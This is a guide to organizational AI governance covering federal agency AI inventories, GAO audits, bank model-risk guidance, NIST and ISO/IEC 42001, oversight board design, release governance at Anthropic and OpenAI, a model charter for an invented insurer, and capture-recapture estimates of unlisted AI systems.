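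Agencies also listed 110 uses that fall into a category presumed to be high-impact but that they had determined were not. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analyzed the inventory for Brookings, told FedScoop that the "principal basis" test is extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier policy, said it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Her test would be simpler to apply consistently, but it would cover many more systems, including trivial ones, and leave reviewers less time for each. Under the current test, if a recruiter reads an AI ranking of applicants before deciding whom to interview, two honest officials could easily disagree about whether the ranking was a principal basis for the decision.

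Agencies also make the decision in different ways. According to FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025), the Department of Energy set up a working group that wrote a checklist, while the Department of Transportation has a committee of experts advise its chief AI officer.

### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what 28 agencies said or published around the deadline. The results were mixed:

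| Agency | Position after 3 April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Labor | Said it had paused or ended every use that fell short; listed one high-impact use |
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the risk-management fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed unfinished monitoring plans and no completed independent review |
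| State | Gave no information about an appeal process for its two remaining high-impact uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Removed the high-impact label from a records system; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | Removed the label from both of its deployed high-impact uses |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Transportation, Commerce | Posted no updated inventory and did not answer FedScoop |

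The last group includes some of the heaviest users of AI in law enforcement. Homeland Security, for instance, runs an app, Mobile Fortify, that agents use to photograph people and match them against a database. The department had been in a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. Because of its silence, outsiders couldn't check whether it was following the rules, though the silence doesn't prove that it was breaking them.

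Brookings found that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required information about risk. These gaps don't prove that safeguards were missing, since an agency may have tested a tool and failed to report it. Even complete information isn't conclusive. Seven of the nine risk-management fields on OMB's form are multiple-choice questions, such as whether anyone has tested the AI before deployment, and a "yes" reveals little about how good the test was.

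The removed labels are harder to judge. Energy's two uses were Microsoft's Copilot and Copilot Studio at the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and a general office assistant may well not be a principal basis for anything important. Still, the timing suggests that the deadline prompted the change. Removing the label exempts a use from all seven practices, whereas a waiver covers only the practices it names and requires yearly paperwork, so it is not surprising that waivers are rare. None of the roughly 20 compliance plans that FedScoop found in 2025 reported one. In April 2026, FedScoop found one at Energy, for a document-search tool that the department didn't class as high-impact.

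This is a problem for any organization whose rules depend on how a system is labeled. If the invented insurer's oversight body reported only the share of high-impact systems that comply, the figure would improve each time a department got a noncompliant system removed from that category.

### What auditors found at two agencies

Agencies write their own inventory entries, so outside checks are valuable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published detailed findings on two of them in 2026. Two agencies are too few to show what is typical, but the auditors could interview staff and compare the inventory with other records.

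GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. In June 2025 the IRS's internal inventory listed 126 active uses of AI, up from 10 in 2022. GAO found at least one flaw in each of 62 entries. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth of the entries omitted whether the use was active or what stage it had reached.

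Some uses were missing altogether. The IRS pays the company ID.me to verify taxpayers' identities, partly with biometric technology, but the officials in charge of the contract didn't know that the company used AI. The criminal investigation unit had also left out several tools that gather online information for building cases. These omissions mattered because OMB's presumed high-impact categories include uses in law enforcement and biometrics. The staff responsible for the missing entries knew that the IRS had rules for AI but didn't realize that those rules covered tools under contract.

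The IRS added other uses to the inventory late. It began work in November 2022 on a tool to spot employees who might be a security threat, but didn't list it until June 2025. GAO also disagreed with the IRS about what counts as one use. The IRS had built a model to select tax returns for research audits, and by then two other units were also using it to help choose whom to audit for noncompliance. The IRS listed all three uses as a single entry, but GAO wanted separate entries because the risks to taxpayers could differ.

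The IRS weakened its central checks on AI. Under its 2024 policy, AI uses went through a central review whose depth depended on their risk. The agency suspended those reviews in March 2025, citing changes in federal guidance, and left oversight to the business units. After staff cuts, the team that ran the inventory also stopped its quality checks and began to accept partial entries, reasoning that a name and a contact person were better than no entry. That seems reasonable for a short-staffed team, but a reviewer can do little with such an entry. In February 2026 the IRS restored central review for certain aspects of high-impact uses.

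The lack of coordination also cost money. GAO counted at least six AI uses that extracted data from paper tax forms. Five units had acquired them from different vendors. Officials in another unit had built a tool to identify audit issues, and said they might have reused a colleague's tool if they had known about it earlier. Departments that see an inventory only as a compliance chore may be more willing to maintain it if it saves them from buying the same thing twice.

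According to GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*, the Small Business Administration (SBA) published its first inventory of its AI uses on 12 March 2026, more than five years after a presidential order first called for such inventories. From 2021 to 2023 its officials believed they had nothing to report, although the agency was using machine learning to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Nobody had asked about AI outside the chief information officer's department. In 2024 the SBA compiled an internal list of 21 uses but never published it. Officials couldn't explain why, because the people responsible had left without documenting their decisions.

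GAO recommended written procedures and clearly assigned roles, and the SBA agreed. A bill in Congress would require the SBA to carry out the recommendation. Both audits suggest that the inventory depends heavily on a few people having time to maintain it and on someone being able to take over when they leave.

### Bank supervision after the 2026 change

Large US banks kept lists of their models and had independent staff check the models long before most organizations had AI to oversee. This practice grew out of 2011 guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve's version, SR 11-7, called for each bank to put someone in charge of a firm-wide inventory of models in use, in development and recently retired.

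It also called for validation by people who had neither built the model nor depended on it. They were to examine whether the reasoning behind the model was sound, monitor the model in use and compare its predictions with what happened. For the invented insurer's pricing model, an actuary from outside the pricing team would question the choice of variables, and later compare the medical costs the model predicted with the claims customers made. Besides being independent, validators need enough standing for the builders to act on their objections.

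On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, which many descriptions of AI governance still cite. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted the same text. The new guidance still covers validation, monitoring, clear responsibilities and products from vendors, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). But supervisors expect practice to vary with a bank's size and risks, and the guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. US supervisors therefore recommend independent validation rather than require it.

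The guidance also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) because the agencies consider them new and fast-changing. Other AI models remain covered, as Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes. If the invented insurer were a large US bank, the guidance would apply to its pricing model but not to its chatbot. Supervisors' general expectations about risk management and governance still apply to the excluded tools, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. But those expectations are much less specific, so two banks could check similar chatbots in very different ways.

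Supervisors have begun to fill this gap through bank examinations. By June 2026 they were asking about AI during routine visits, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). The OCC's (2026) framework for examiners covers what the agency calls "Super Intelligence", including agents, in ordinary business such as lending, payments and customer service. Its sixteen components include a defined purpose for each use, a risk classification, human controls, testing, and internal audit with independent challenge. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the state supervisors' umbrella group has published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks.

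In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that regulators were stepping up their efforts further. A bank that dropped its inventory because the April guidance is not binding would probably struggle to answer the examiners' questions.

### The NIST framework

Organizations outside government and banking often start from the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that develops standards and measurement methods. The framework is voluntary, and NIST published the first version in January 2023. It has four functions. Map means understanding a system's context and risks, Measure means testing and tracking those risks, and Manage means deciding what to do about them. Govern concerns the whole organization and supports the other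 three.

Govern calls for written policies that staff follow, clear roles, training, and executives who take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. Under Govern, the organization should also inventory its AI systems, plan periodic reviews, decide how people will oversee AI, and have a way to retire systems safely. Another part covers suppliers, including what to do when a vendor's system fails.

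The framework describes these as outcomes and leaves the methods to the organization, so both a hospital and a software company can use it. An oversight body could reasonably use it as a checklist when it starts work. But the framework has no pass mark, and NIST does not certify anyone against it. If a vendor tells the invented insurer that it "follows NIST", that claim alone does not show what the vendor has done. The insurer still needs to ask for the inventory, the names of the people responsible and the latest test results.

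### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certificates

ISO/IEC 42001 is more formal, and an outside body can certify that an organization complies with it. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published the standard in December 2023. It covers AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organization uses to direct its work on AI. It resembles ISO/IEC 27001, which many companies already use for information security.

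The organization first defines the scope, which may be the whole company or one part of it. Senior management sets an AI policy and assigns responsibilities. The organization assesses its risks, chooses how to treat them and compares its choices with a list of 38 controls in an annex. It can leave out a control if it explains why.

The standard also requires the organization to assess the consequences of its AI systems for individuals, groups and society. This impact assessment must cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and the organization must record the result and take it into account in the risk assessment. It must repeat the impact assessment at planned intervals and when it proposes significant changes. For the CV-screening tool, the risk assessment might concentrate on harms to the organization, such as lawsuits and bad hires, while the impact assessment would cover what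 happens to an applicant whom the tool wrongly ranks last.

Two further requirements concern whether the management system itself works. In an internal audit, impartial auditors check at planned intervals that the organization follows both the standard and its own rules. In a management review, senior managers consider the audit results, the monitoring data and any unresolved problems, and decide what to change. A management review could have helped at the SBA, because senior managers who met regularly and kept written minutes would have found it difficult to overlook several years of missing inventories.

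Independent certification bodies, not ISO, issue certificates, usually for three years with a shorter audit every year. A certificate shows that outside auditors examined a sample of records, interviewed staff, and found that the management system within the stated scope met the standard. This provides some assurance, because an organization with no inventory or no internal audit should fail.

Certification to the standard doesn't show that any particular AI system is accurate, fair or lawful. The standard sets no threshold for error rates or for differences between groups, so a company can follow its procedures and still approve a poor tool. The company also chooses and pays its certification body, which may make the auditors more lenient.

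A certificate can also have a narrow scope. If the invented insurer certified only its actuarial department, which runs 12 of the 110 known systems, it could advertise the certificate even though 89 percent of its known systems were not covered. When a vendor presents a certificate, a reviewer should therefore read the scope statement, ask which controls the vendor left out and check that the certificate covers the product.

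An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also does not create a presumption of compliance with the EU AI Act, because ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard. The European standards bodies have been drafting a separate standard for the quality management system that Article 17 requires.

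## The oversight body: its duties, members and powers

Most organizations can decide who sits on their oversight body and whether it can refuse a system. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, divide the problem into five choices: the body's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions, and its resources. They wrote with the developers of the most advanced AI in mind, but an insurer or a hospital faces most of the same choices. They give arguments for and against each option but do not test which boards work.

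### What the body is responsible for

An oversight body can advise the board of directors, review systems before release, help with risk assessments, examine the company's risk management as a whole, interpret its ethics principles, or receive reports from whistleblowers. It can also combine several of these.

An oversight body's advice to directors achieves little if they care mainly about profit, because the body usually can't force them to act. Reviewing AI systems before release has more potential, since the company can still prevent harm at that point, but the reviewers need expertise, time and some influence over the decision.

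Helping with risk assessments can make other teams less careful. If the invented insurer's actuaries expect the oversight body to catch errors in the pricing model, they may test it less thoroughly themselves, although the body has only read their summary. Schuett and colleagues suggest telling other teams what they can expect from the body.

Examining the company's risk management takes a lot of time and requires expertise that most members won't have, and internal auditors often do it already. Interpreting principles is useful only if the company takes its principles seriously. Acting as a contact point for whistleblowers could help an engineer whose manager wants to release an unsafe model, if employees trust the body and at least one member has relevant experience. Schuett and colleagues find this role promising but warn that it could easily make things worse.

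For consistent oversight, reviewing individual systems matters most. A body that only advises directors and interprets principles might never look at the CV-screening tool.

### Inside or outside the organization

An external board is a separate legal entity with a contract. The best-known example is Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds a trust, which funds and manages a company that contracts with the board's members. An external board is more independent than an internal one, and the contract can oblige the company it oversees to follow its decisions. But outsiders take longer to learn how the company works, and few companies want to give up that much control.

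Members of an internal board are employees, so they know whom to ask. But senior managers can dissolve the board at any time, and a member who objects to a profitable product may damage her career.

An organization with 110 systems probably has to do most of its oversight internally. An external board that meets a few times a year could examine a handful of difficult cases, but it would be unlikely to notice a new feature in a video-call tool. An internal body can still invite an outside expert to join.

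### Choosing the members, and Google's external council

Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council shows how much depends on the first appointments. Google announced the eight-member council in 2019, with plans for four meetings a year and a published summary of the discussions. Two of the appointees were controversial, and employees petitioned to remove them. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned publicly in protest. Google shut the council down one week after announcing it.

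The council failed before its formal powers could matter. If people don't accept an oversight body's members as suitable judges, they will dispute its verdicts whatever powers its charter grants. Schuett and colleagues recommend that someone with enough time and expertise, often a special committee, choose the first members. They add that a board is more independent if it appoints later members itself. To protect that independence, a company should be able to remove members only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as breaking the code of conduct, and never for the substance of their decisions.

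Most of the boards that Schuett and colleagues examined had between 10 and 20 members. A larger board can handle more cases and include more kinds of expertise. A smaller one agrees more easily, but a single conflict of interest has more influence on the result. Most boards need technical, legal and ethical knowledge. Senior members get information more easily and directors listen to them, which is especially useful to a board that can only advise. But senior members are also very busy, so junior staff often end up doing the work.

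The workload is easy to underestimate. If the invented insurer's oversight body met monthly and looked at each of the 110 known systems once a year, it would cover about nine per meeting. At 20 minutes each, that would take about three hours, not including time for newly proposed systems.

### Votes, quorums and meetings

Voting rules can determine whether a board approves a system. On a board of ten, a majority of all members is six votes. If the rules require only a majority of those present and seven attend, four votes are enough, so a minority of the board can approve a system. A quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part, limits how small that minority can be.

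Schuett and colleagues warn that a quorum or majority set too high can bias a board towards inaction. If every system needs approval before it runs, a board without a quorum blocks them all, and departments will start looking for ways around it. But if systems may run unless the board objects, the lack of a quorum means that none can be stopped.

A board also needs a way to meet quickly. Meta's Oversight Board gives members at least eight weeks' notice of in-person meetings, but it can hold remote ones with two days' notice, or less in an emergency. A board that can hold special meetings only at the company's request will struggle to respond to an emergency.

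Members with a conflict of interest must abstain. Such conflicts will be common in an internal body, because the people who understand a system best tend to be those who built it or asked for it. For example, the head of human resources can best explain how recruiters use the CV-screening tool, but she shouldn't vote on it.

### Advice or binding decisions, and Axon's ethics board

Axon, a company that makes Tasers and other police equipment, had an ethics board with many of the features that usually help such boards succeed. The board had eleven paid members and published two annual reports. An outside group, the Policing Project, supplied staff, research and drafts. But in 2022, without first consulting the board, Axon announced plans to develop Taser-equipped drones for use in schools. Nine of the eleven members resigned, which effectively ended the board after three years. Later that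 year Axon announced a new council, which gives feedback on a limited number of products.

An advisory board has influence only as long as the company asks for its advice. The strongest remaining option for the members of Axon's board was to resign, which drew attention to the drones but left nobody on the board to review the company's next product. A rule requiring Axon to bring certain products to the board before announcing them would have expanded the board's powers only modestly and addressed the immediate problem.

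Oversight boards whose decisions legally bind the company are probably more effective, according to Schuett and colleagues, but in 2023 the only such board they knew of was Meta's. Even under a contract, a company can still disobey the board, and the worst legal consequence is liability for breach. The contract can also let the company's directors override the oversight board, for instance by the same voting majority.

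A chief executive can order departments not to run an AI system without the internal oversight body's approval, just as companies set spending limits. The body can hardly make its decisions legally binding on its own employer, but employees generally follow a chief executive's orders. The main weakness is that the chief executive can also make exceptions, so the organization should record who made each one and why.

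### Money and information

Budgets vary widely. Meta's Oversight Board has had $20 million a year. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting attended, so with two official meetings a year its eleven members would have cost at most $165,000 plus travel. A company that pays a board directly can threaten to withhold the money. Meta reduced this problem by funding the trust several years in advance. Members of an internal body are already on the payroll, but they usually need time away from their other work.

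Information is harder to obtain. A department can omit an awkward test result, delay it or place it deep in a long report, sometimes without meaning to mislead anyone. Schuett and colleagues expect management's reports to be too positive and whistleblowers' reports too negative. They consider internal auditors and outside assurance providers the most objective sources, and advise boards to check important facts against more than one source. For example, if human resources says recruiters routinely override the CV-screening tool, the oversight body should ask for the logs to check this.

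### What eight review boards looked like in practice

These arguments are largely theoretical. *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) provides evidence from working boards, based on interviews with 17 people between July and September 2023. Most of them built, used or evaluated AI or did data science, and a few researched responsible AI. Eight came from industry, and three each from government, universities and nonprofits.

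Eight of the 17 reported that their organization had a board or committee that reviewed algorithms:

| Sector | Members | What the board reviewed | When it met | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Privacy officers, researchers, industry and nonprofit representatives | Systems, in depth that depended on risk | Quarterly | Someone else; the board had no decision power |
| Tech | At least one technical and one sociotechnical expert | Documentation | Before releases | Someone else |
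| Health | One-third from leadership | Everything | Before releases | The board, by majority |
| Health | Experts in ethics, privacy, security, law, operations and clinical work | Documentation | Monthly | The board, unanimously |
| Health | At least a regulatory expert, a biostatistician and an operational leader | Everything | Monthly, with other reviews in writing or before releases | The co-chairs |
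| Health | Clinicians | Whatever developers asked it to review | No fixed meetings; members worked separately | Someone else |
| Finance (two boards) | Model risk officers, with help from data scientists | Everything, in depth that depended on risk | No fixed meetings; members worked separately | The board, by consensus |

Five of the eight boards could block a system. The other three, which included the only one in government and the only one in tech, could only advise. Five boards relied on volunteers, and three made membership part of certain jobs. Two interviewees said they had more volunteers than they needed, but another found it hard to get timely work from people whose main job was something else. On boards with 12 or more members, groups of three or four did the individual reviews.

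None of the boards scheduled meetings more than once a month, and much of their work was reading documents. One organization used to require every developer to present a report to the board in person, but stopped when this became too burdensome. Written review also leaves a record, though it gives members less chance to hear one another's doubts.

Approval times varied even more than the boards did. One interviewee in finance said that low-risk models could get approval almost instantly and more complex ones in two weeks to a month. An interviewee in health said that approval took more than a year for tools used with electronic health records, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each. A wait that long gives developers a strong reason to avoid review by describing a tool as something other than AI.

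Hadley and colleagues also asked interviewees about institutional review boards, the committees that protect human subjects in research, and none considered them sufficient for AI. Among other limitations, the boards review only research, data projects are often exempt, and the boards aren't designed to monitor a system for years after deployment.

Ten of the 17 interviewees said that fitting internal governance into existing procedures helps it succeed. In finance, for example, the review of algorithms became part of established risk management. Six mentioned support from leadership, and some considered this the most important factor because staff, money and attention tend to come with it. One interviewee said that people care if their boss does. Six mentioned receptive developers, and six mentioned an existing culture of regulation.

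The most common difficulty was the tension between responsible AI and profit, which thirteen interviewees described. Seven interviewees said that people saw governance as a cost because it slowed development. Two interviewees from finance and health said instead that their organizations would not compromise on governance even when it was expensive. Other problems included monitoring deployed systems and reviewing vendors' products, with seven mentions each. Six interviewees mentioned enforcement, which was especially difficult where the board could not block a system.

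Hadley and colleagues conclude that review boards are among the more effective approaches, but their evidence comes from interviews. The interviewees struggled to define success, and none gave a clear threshold. Some boards counted reviews and approvals, and one organization treated the absence of public failures as a sign of success. A board that approved everything without reading it would score well on the first measure and could also avoid public failures by chance.

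The sample is also small and deliberately selected. The researchers contacted 35 people, partly through conferences and acquaintances, and looked for those likely to take part in responsible AI work. They chose technical staff over executives, who might have described the same boards differently. Half of the boards were in health. The interviews took place before the EU adopted its AI Act, so newer boards may well look different. The study shows that very different designs exist and gives good clues about what can go wrong, but it can't establish which design prevents the most harm.

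### A committee or one responsible officer

An organization can also give the decision to one person. Four interviewees had such an officer in their organization, often a chief AI officer or chief data officer, and three of the four also had a board. Interviewees liked the speed and the clear responsibility. They worried about overwork, conflicts of interest, gaps in knowledge, the influence of one personality, and what happens when the officer leaves. They generally preferred a committee, although people who work with committees may be inclined to prefer them.

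A committee has its own weaknesses. It is slower, and each member can assume that somebody else has read the test results. Members can also compromise on conditions that none of them really supports. If the committee approves a bad system, it may be hard to establish who was responsible.

The two arrangements work reasonably well together. An officer can maintain the inventory, approve routine tools and prepare the harder cases for a committee to decide. The invented insurer's coding assistant would probably need only the officer's approval, but the pricing model should go to the committee. Someone else still needs to check the officer's routine decisions occasionally, because the officer also decides what counts as routine.

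### Who decides at Anthropic and OpenAI

The developers of the most advanced AI models have published unusually detailed rules about who may decide to release a model. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive has a central role in the decision, a body above management can intervene, and no internal committee makes the final decision.

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026, internal experts write a report on the catastrophic risks of the company's models, and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. The policy does not set out what happens if they disagree. They must promptly send their decision and the internal criticism to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust,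 a body that helps choose the company's directors.

The board and the trust must both approve the report themselves in one case, when the decision depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little risk because other companies' models are already dangerous. A second approval is sensible here because almost any developer could use that argument to justify almost any release.

The policy also has practical rules that other organizations could copy. Staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and can choose a recipient other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. At least 200 employees see the complete risk report. Outside reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there, and the trust must approve them. About once a year, a third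 party checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

The people who decide whether Anthropic pauses have more discretion now than under its original policy, so it matters more who they are and who can object. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The current policy commits it to delay only in certain situations that depend on what its competitors are doing, and allows it to pause in others.

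OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a committee that only advises. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group examines a model's capabilities and safeguards, and can recommend release, more tests or stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and also appoints its chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster", meaning that leadership can decide without it.

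The board of directors provides the stronger check because it can reverse a decision. OpenAI (2025) stated in an update on its voluntary commitments that the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a major release until the company has resolved safety concerns. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission when they make safety and security decisions. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured that duty when they allowed the company to restructure. For EU purposes, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* assigns the directors of the company's Irish subsidiary to oversee systemic risk, the role described in Commitment 8 of the EU code.

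In August 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. Neither side disputed that the company had divided the work by subject. Specialists may well assess each risk better, but someone still has to compare their judgments.

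Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was also revising the framework that month. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, the highest level of capability. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model Astra had reached that level for cybersecurity. In November, the company began letting four outside organizations assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, under protocols that cover disputes and conflicts of interest, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

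An insurer doesn't face catastrophic risks on this scale, and its chief executive shouldn't have to approve every chatbot. But two ideas in the companies' rules suit any organization. Staff need a way to report a problem without going through the person responsible for it, and somebody above management should be able to reverse a release.

### A model charter

The following charter is for the invented insurer. It makes stopping a system easier than approving one, because a mistaken suspension usually does less harm than leaving a harmful system running. But switching off the claims-checking tool could delay payments to sick customers, so every department has to plan how it would manage without its system.

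The body has seven members and a quorum of five, so it could not make a decision if one member had a conflict of interest and two were on holiday. Every member therefore has a deputy. Approval requires four votes however many members attend, so three people cannot approve a system at a poorly attended meeting.

The charter also covers the 110 systems already in use, which can keep running until a review date unless somebody suspends them. Switching them all off until the body had reviewed them would halt the company's work, and exempting them would exclude most of the systems the body is meant to oversee. Managers can overrule the body's judgment about risk on appeal, but they can't make an unlawful system lawful.

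| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Scope | The body covers every AI system that the company builds, buys or receives in a software update, including pilots. A new system needs approval for a stated purpose from the body or, in routine cases, from the AI officer. The body sets a review date for each system already in use. |
| Members | Risk management (chair), compliance, data protection, IT security, actuarial, human resources and customer service each have one vote and a named deputy. Internal auditors may attend but do not vote. |
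| Right to stop a system | The chair or any two members may suspend a system immediately. The body meets within five working days to confirm or lift the suspension, and the system stays off until then. Each department keeps a written plan for working without its system. |
| Quorum and votes | Five members without a conflict of interest form a quorum. Approval takes four votes. Without a quorum or four votes, a new system does not start. |
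| Conflict of interest | A member must declare a conflict if she built, requested or runs the system, if her pay depends on it, or if she has a financial or close personal tie to the vendor. She may answer questions but leaves before the vote and does not count towards the quorum. Her deputy takes her place only if he has no conflict himself. |
| Escalation | A member who believes that a decision leaves a serious risk may take it to the chief risk officer, or directly to the board's risk committee. Any employee may report an unapproved or harmful system to the body, or to internal audit if the complaint concerns the body. |
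| Appeal | A department head may appeal to the company's executives within ten working days. The executive responsible for that department does not vote, and a refused or suspended system stays off in the meantime. If the executives overrule the body, they record their reasons, name the executive who accepts the risk and inform the board's risk committee. They may not overrule a refusal on the ground that the system would be illegal. |

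## Finding every AI system and sorting it by risk

The charter gives the invented insurer's oversight body power over every AI system in the company, but the body can use that power only on systems it knows about. It also doesn't have time to examine 110 systems equally closely. It therefore needs an inventory and a way to sort the entries by risk.

### What counts as one system

A recruiter may see a CV-screening tool as one system, while an engineer may see three: a program that extracts text from CVs, a model that scores the text, and a module that sorts the scores. If the organization lists the parts separately, each can look harmless, since extracting text, for example, doesn't decide anything about anybody.

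The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat such parts as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. The same applies to AI agents that pass work to one another for a high-risk purpose. A part counts separately only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't feed into the decision. The Commission accepts that people will have to draw this boundary case by case, and suggests describing the system's components, objectives, inputs, outputs and connections to other systems.

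One system can also serve several purposes. The IRS, for example, listed a tax-audit model once, although three units used it differently. The invented insurer keeps one entry per system, with a separate line for each purpose. If underwriters start using the pricing model to decide whom to refuse, that use gets its own line, because being refused insurance harms people differently from being charged a high premium.

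Under the draft guidelines, if an insurer's pricing model has an extra feature that flags fraud, the whole model is still high-risk, unless the feature is really a distinct system. A separate model that only calculates how much capital the insurer must hold is not high-risk, even if it uses the pricing model's output.

### What each entry records

An entry needs enough detail for a reviewer to classify the system without interviewing its owner. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) watched employees of a large company classify their own AI systems under the AI Act. The employees were more confident when a system had a clearly defined purpose, function and context of use. They struggled with systems that had many functions or were still in development. The researchers therefore recommend first asking for the system's inputs, outputs, intended purpose, users and human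 oversight.

The invented insurer's entry for its CV-screening tool might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of recruitment, with a named deputy |
| Purpose | Ranks applicants for office jobs before a recruiter reads their CVs |
| Inputs and outputs | CVs and job descriptions; a score and a ranked list |
| Users and people affected | 14 recruiters; about 6,000 applicants a year |
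| Origin and legal role | Outside vendor; the company is the deployer |
| Connections | Receives CVs from the careers website; sends the list to the interview calendar |
| Human part in the decision | A recruiter reads the top 30 CVs and can move anyone up the list |
| Dates | In use since March 2025; no significant design change known |
| Legal class and risk tier | High-risk (recruitment); high tier; reasons attached |

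The most informative field is probably the one describing the human part in the decision. It shows that nobody reads the CV of the applicant ranked 31st, which would not be clear if the entry said only "a recruiter makes the final decision". The dates matter because the Act exempts older systems.

### How systems escape

Purchase records won't reveal staff's use of free public tools, such as when a claims handler pastes medical letters into a free chatbot. The network log may show that she visited the site, but usually not what she used it for, and it shows nothing if she used her own phone. A ban alone tends to make such use harder to find. The oversight body will learn more if staff can report a tool without being punished and get an approved alternative.

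AI features also arrive in software that the company already owns. The company may have bought the product years before it gained the AI feature and recorded it as "video calls", and the new feature may use the product's existing network address. The invented insurer can require vendors to announce such features in advance. If an existing contract lacks that requirement, someone has to ask the vendor and read the update notes.

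Agents that employees build are even harder to find. Suppose a customer-service manager uses the company's office software to build an agent that reads the complaints mailbox and answers simple messages. She doesn't have to buy anything, and the agent may run under her own login, possibly even after she has moved to another department. The administrator of the office software can often list such agents. The company can also block agents from sending messages or changing records until they have an inventory entry, an owner and an expiry date.

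The invented insurer's inventory has one entry for ordinary personal use of each approved tool, because listing every employee's personal shortcut would soon make it useless. An agent gets its own entry when a whole team relies on it, when it affects people outside the team, or when it can act without someone's approval. Three agents that fetch CVs, summarize them and propose whom to interview would together form one high-risk system, even if the employee who built them thinks of them as office automation.

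### Estimating what is missing

An oversight body can search twice to estimate how many AI systems it has missed. At the invented insurer, one team goes through purchasing records and finds 90 AI systems. Another team, without seeing that list, goes through network logs and finds 80. Sixty systems are on both lists, 30 are only on the first and 20 are only on the second, so the company knows of 110 systems.

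Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark one catch, release it, and see what share of a second catch has marks. Of the 80 systems in the network logs, 60 were also in the purchasing records, or 75 percent. If the two searches are independent, the purchasing records should contain about 75 percent of all systems as well. The 90 systems found there are then 75 percent of the total:

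90 ÷ 0.75 = 120, or in one step, 90 × 80 ÷ 60 = 120

So the inventory is missing about ten systems and covers roughly 92 percent of the total. Chance alone makes this estimate uncertain. The usual formula for the standard error gives √(90 × 80 × 30 × 20 ÷ 60³) = √20, or about 4.5 systems. A rough 95 percent range for the total is therefore 111 to 129, or one to 19 missing systems.

That range assumes independence, meaning that a system in the purchasing records is as likely as any other to appear in the network logs. This is rarely quite true. A popular cloud service generates both invoices and a lot of traffic, while a free tool that two people use occasionally may leave hardly any trace in either place. The lists then overlap more than they would if they were independent, which makes the estimate too low.

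This error can be large. Of the 90 systems in the purchasing records, 60 also appeared in the logs and 30 did not, a ratio of 2 to 1. The estimate assumes the same ratio for systems missing from the purchasing records, so the 20 found only in the logs imply another 10 that are in neither source. If these more obscure systems are harder to detect and their ratio is only 2 to 3, the same 20 imply another 30, and the company would have 140 systems, not 120.

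Dependence between the lists can also make the estimate too high. Software that runs on the company's own servers leaves an invoice but perhaps no outside traffic, and a free website leaves traffic but no invoice. If many systems are of these two kinds, the lists overlap too little, which inflates the estimate. The three numbers alone can't show which error is larger.

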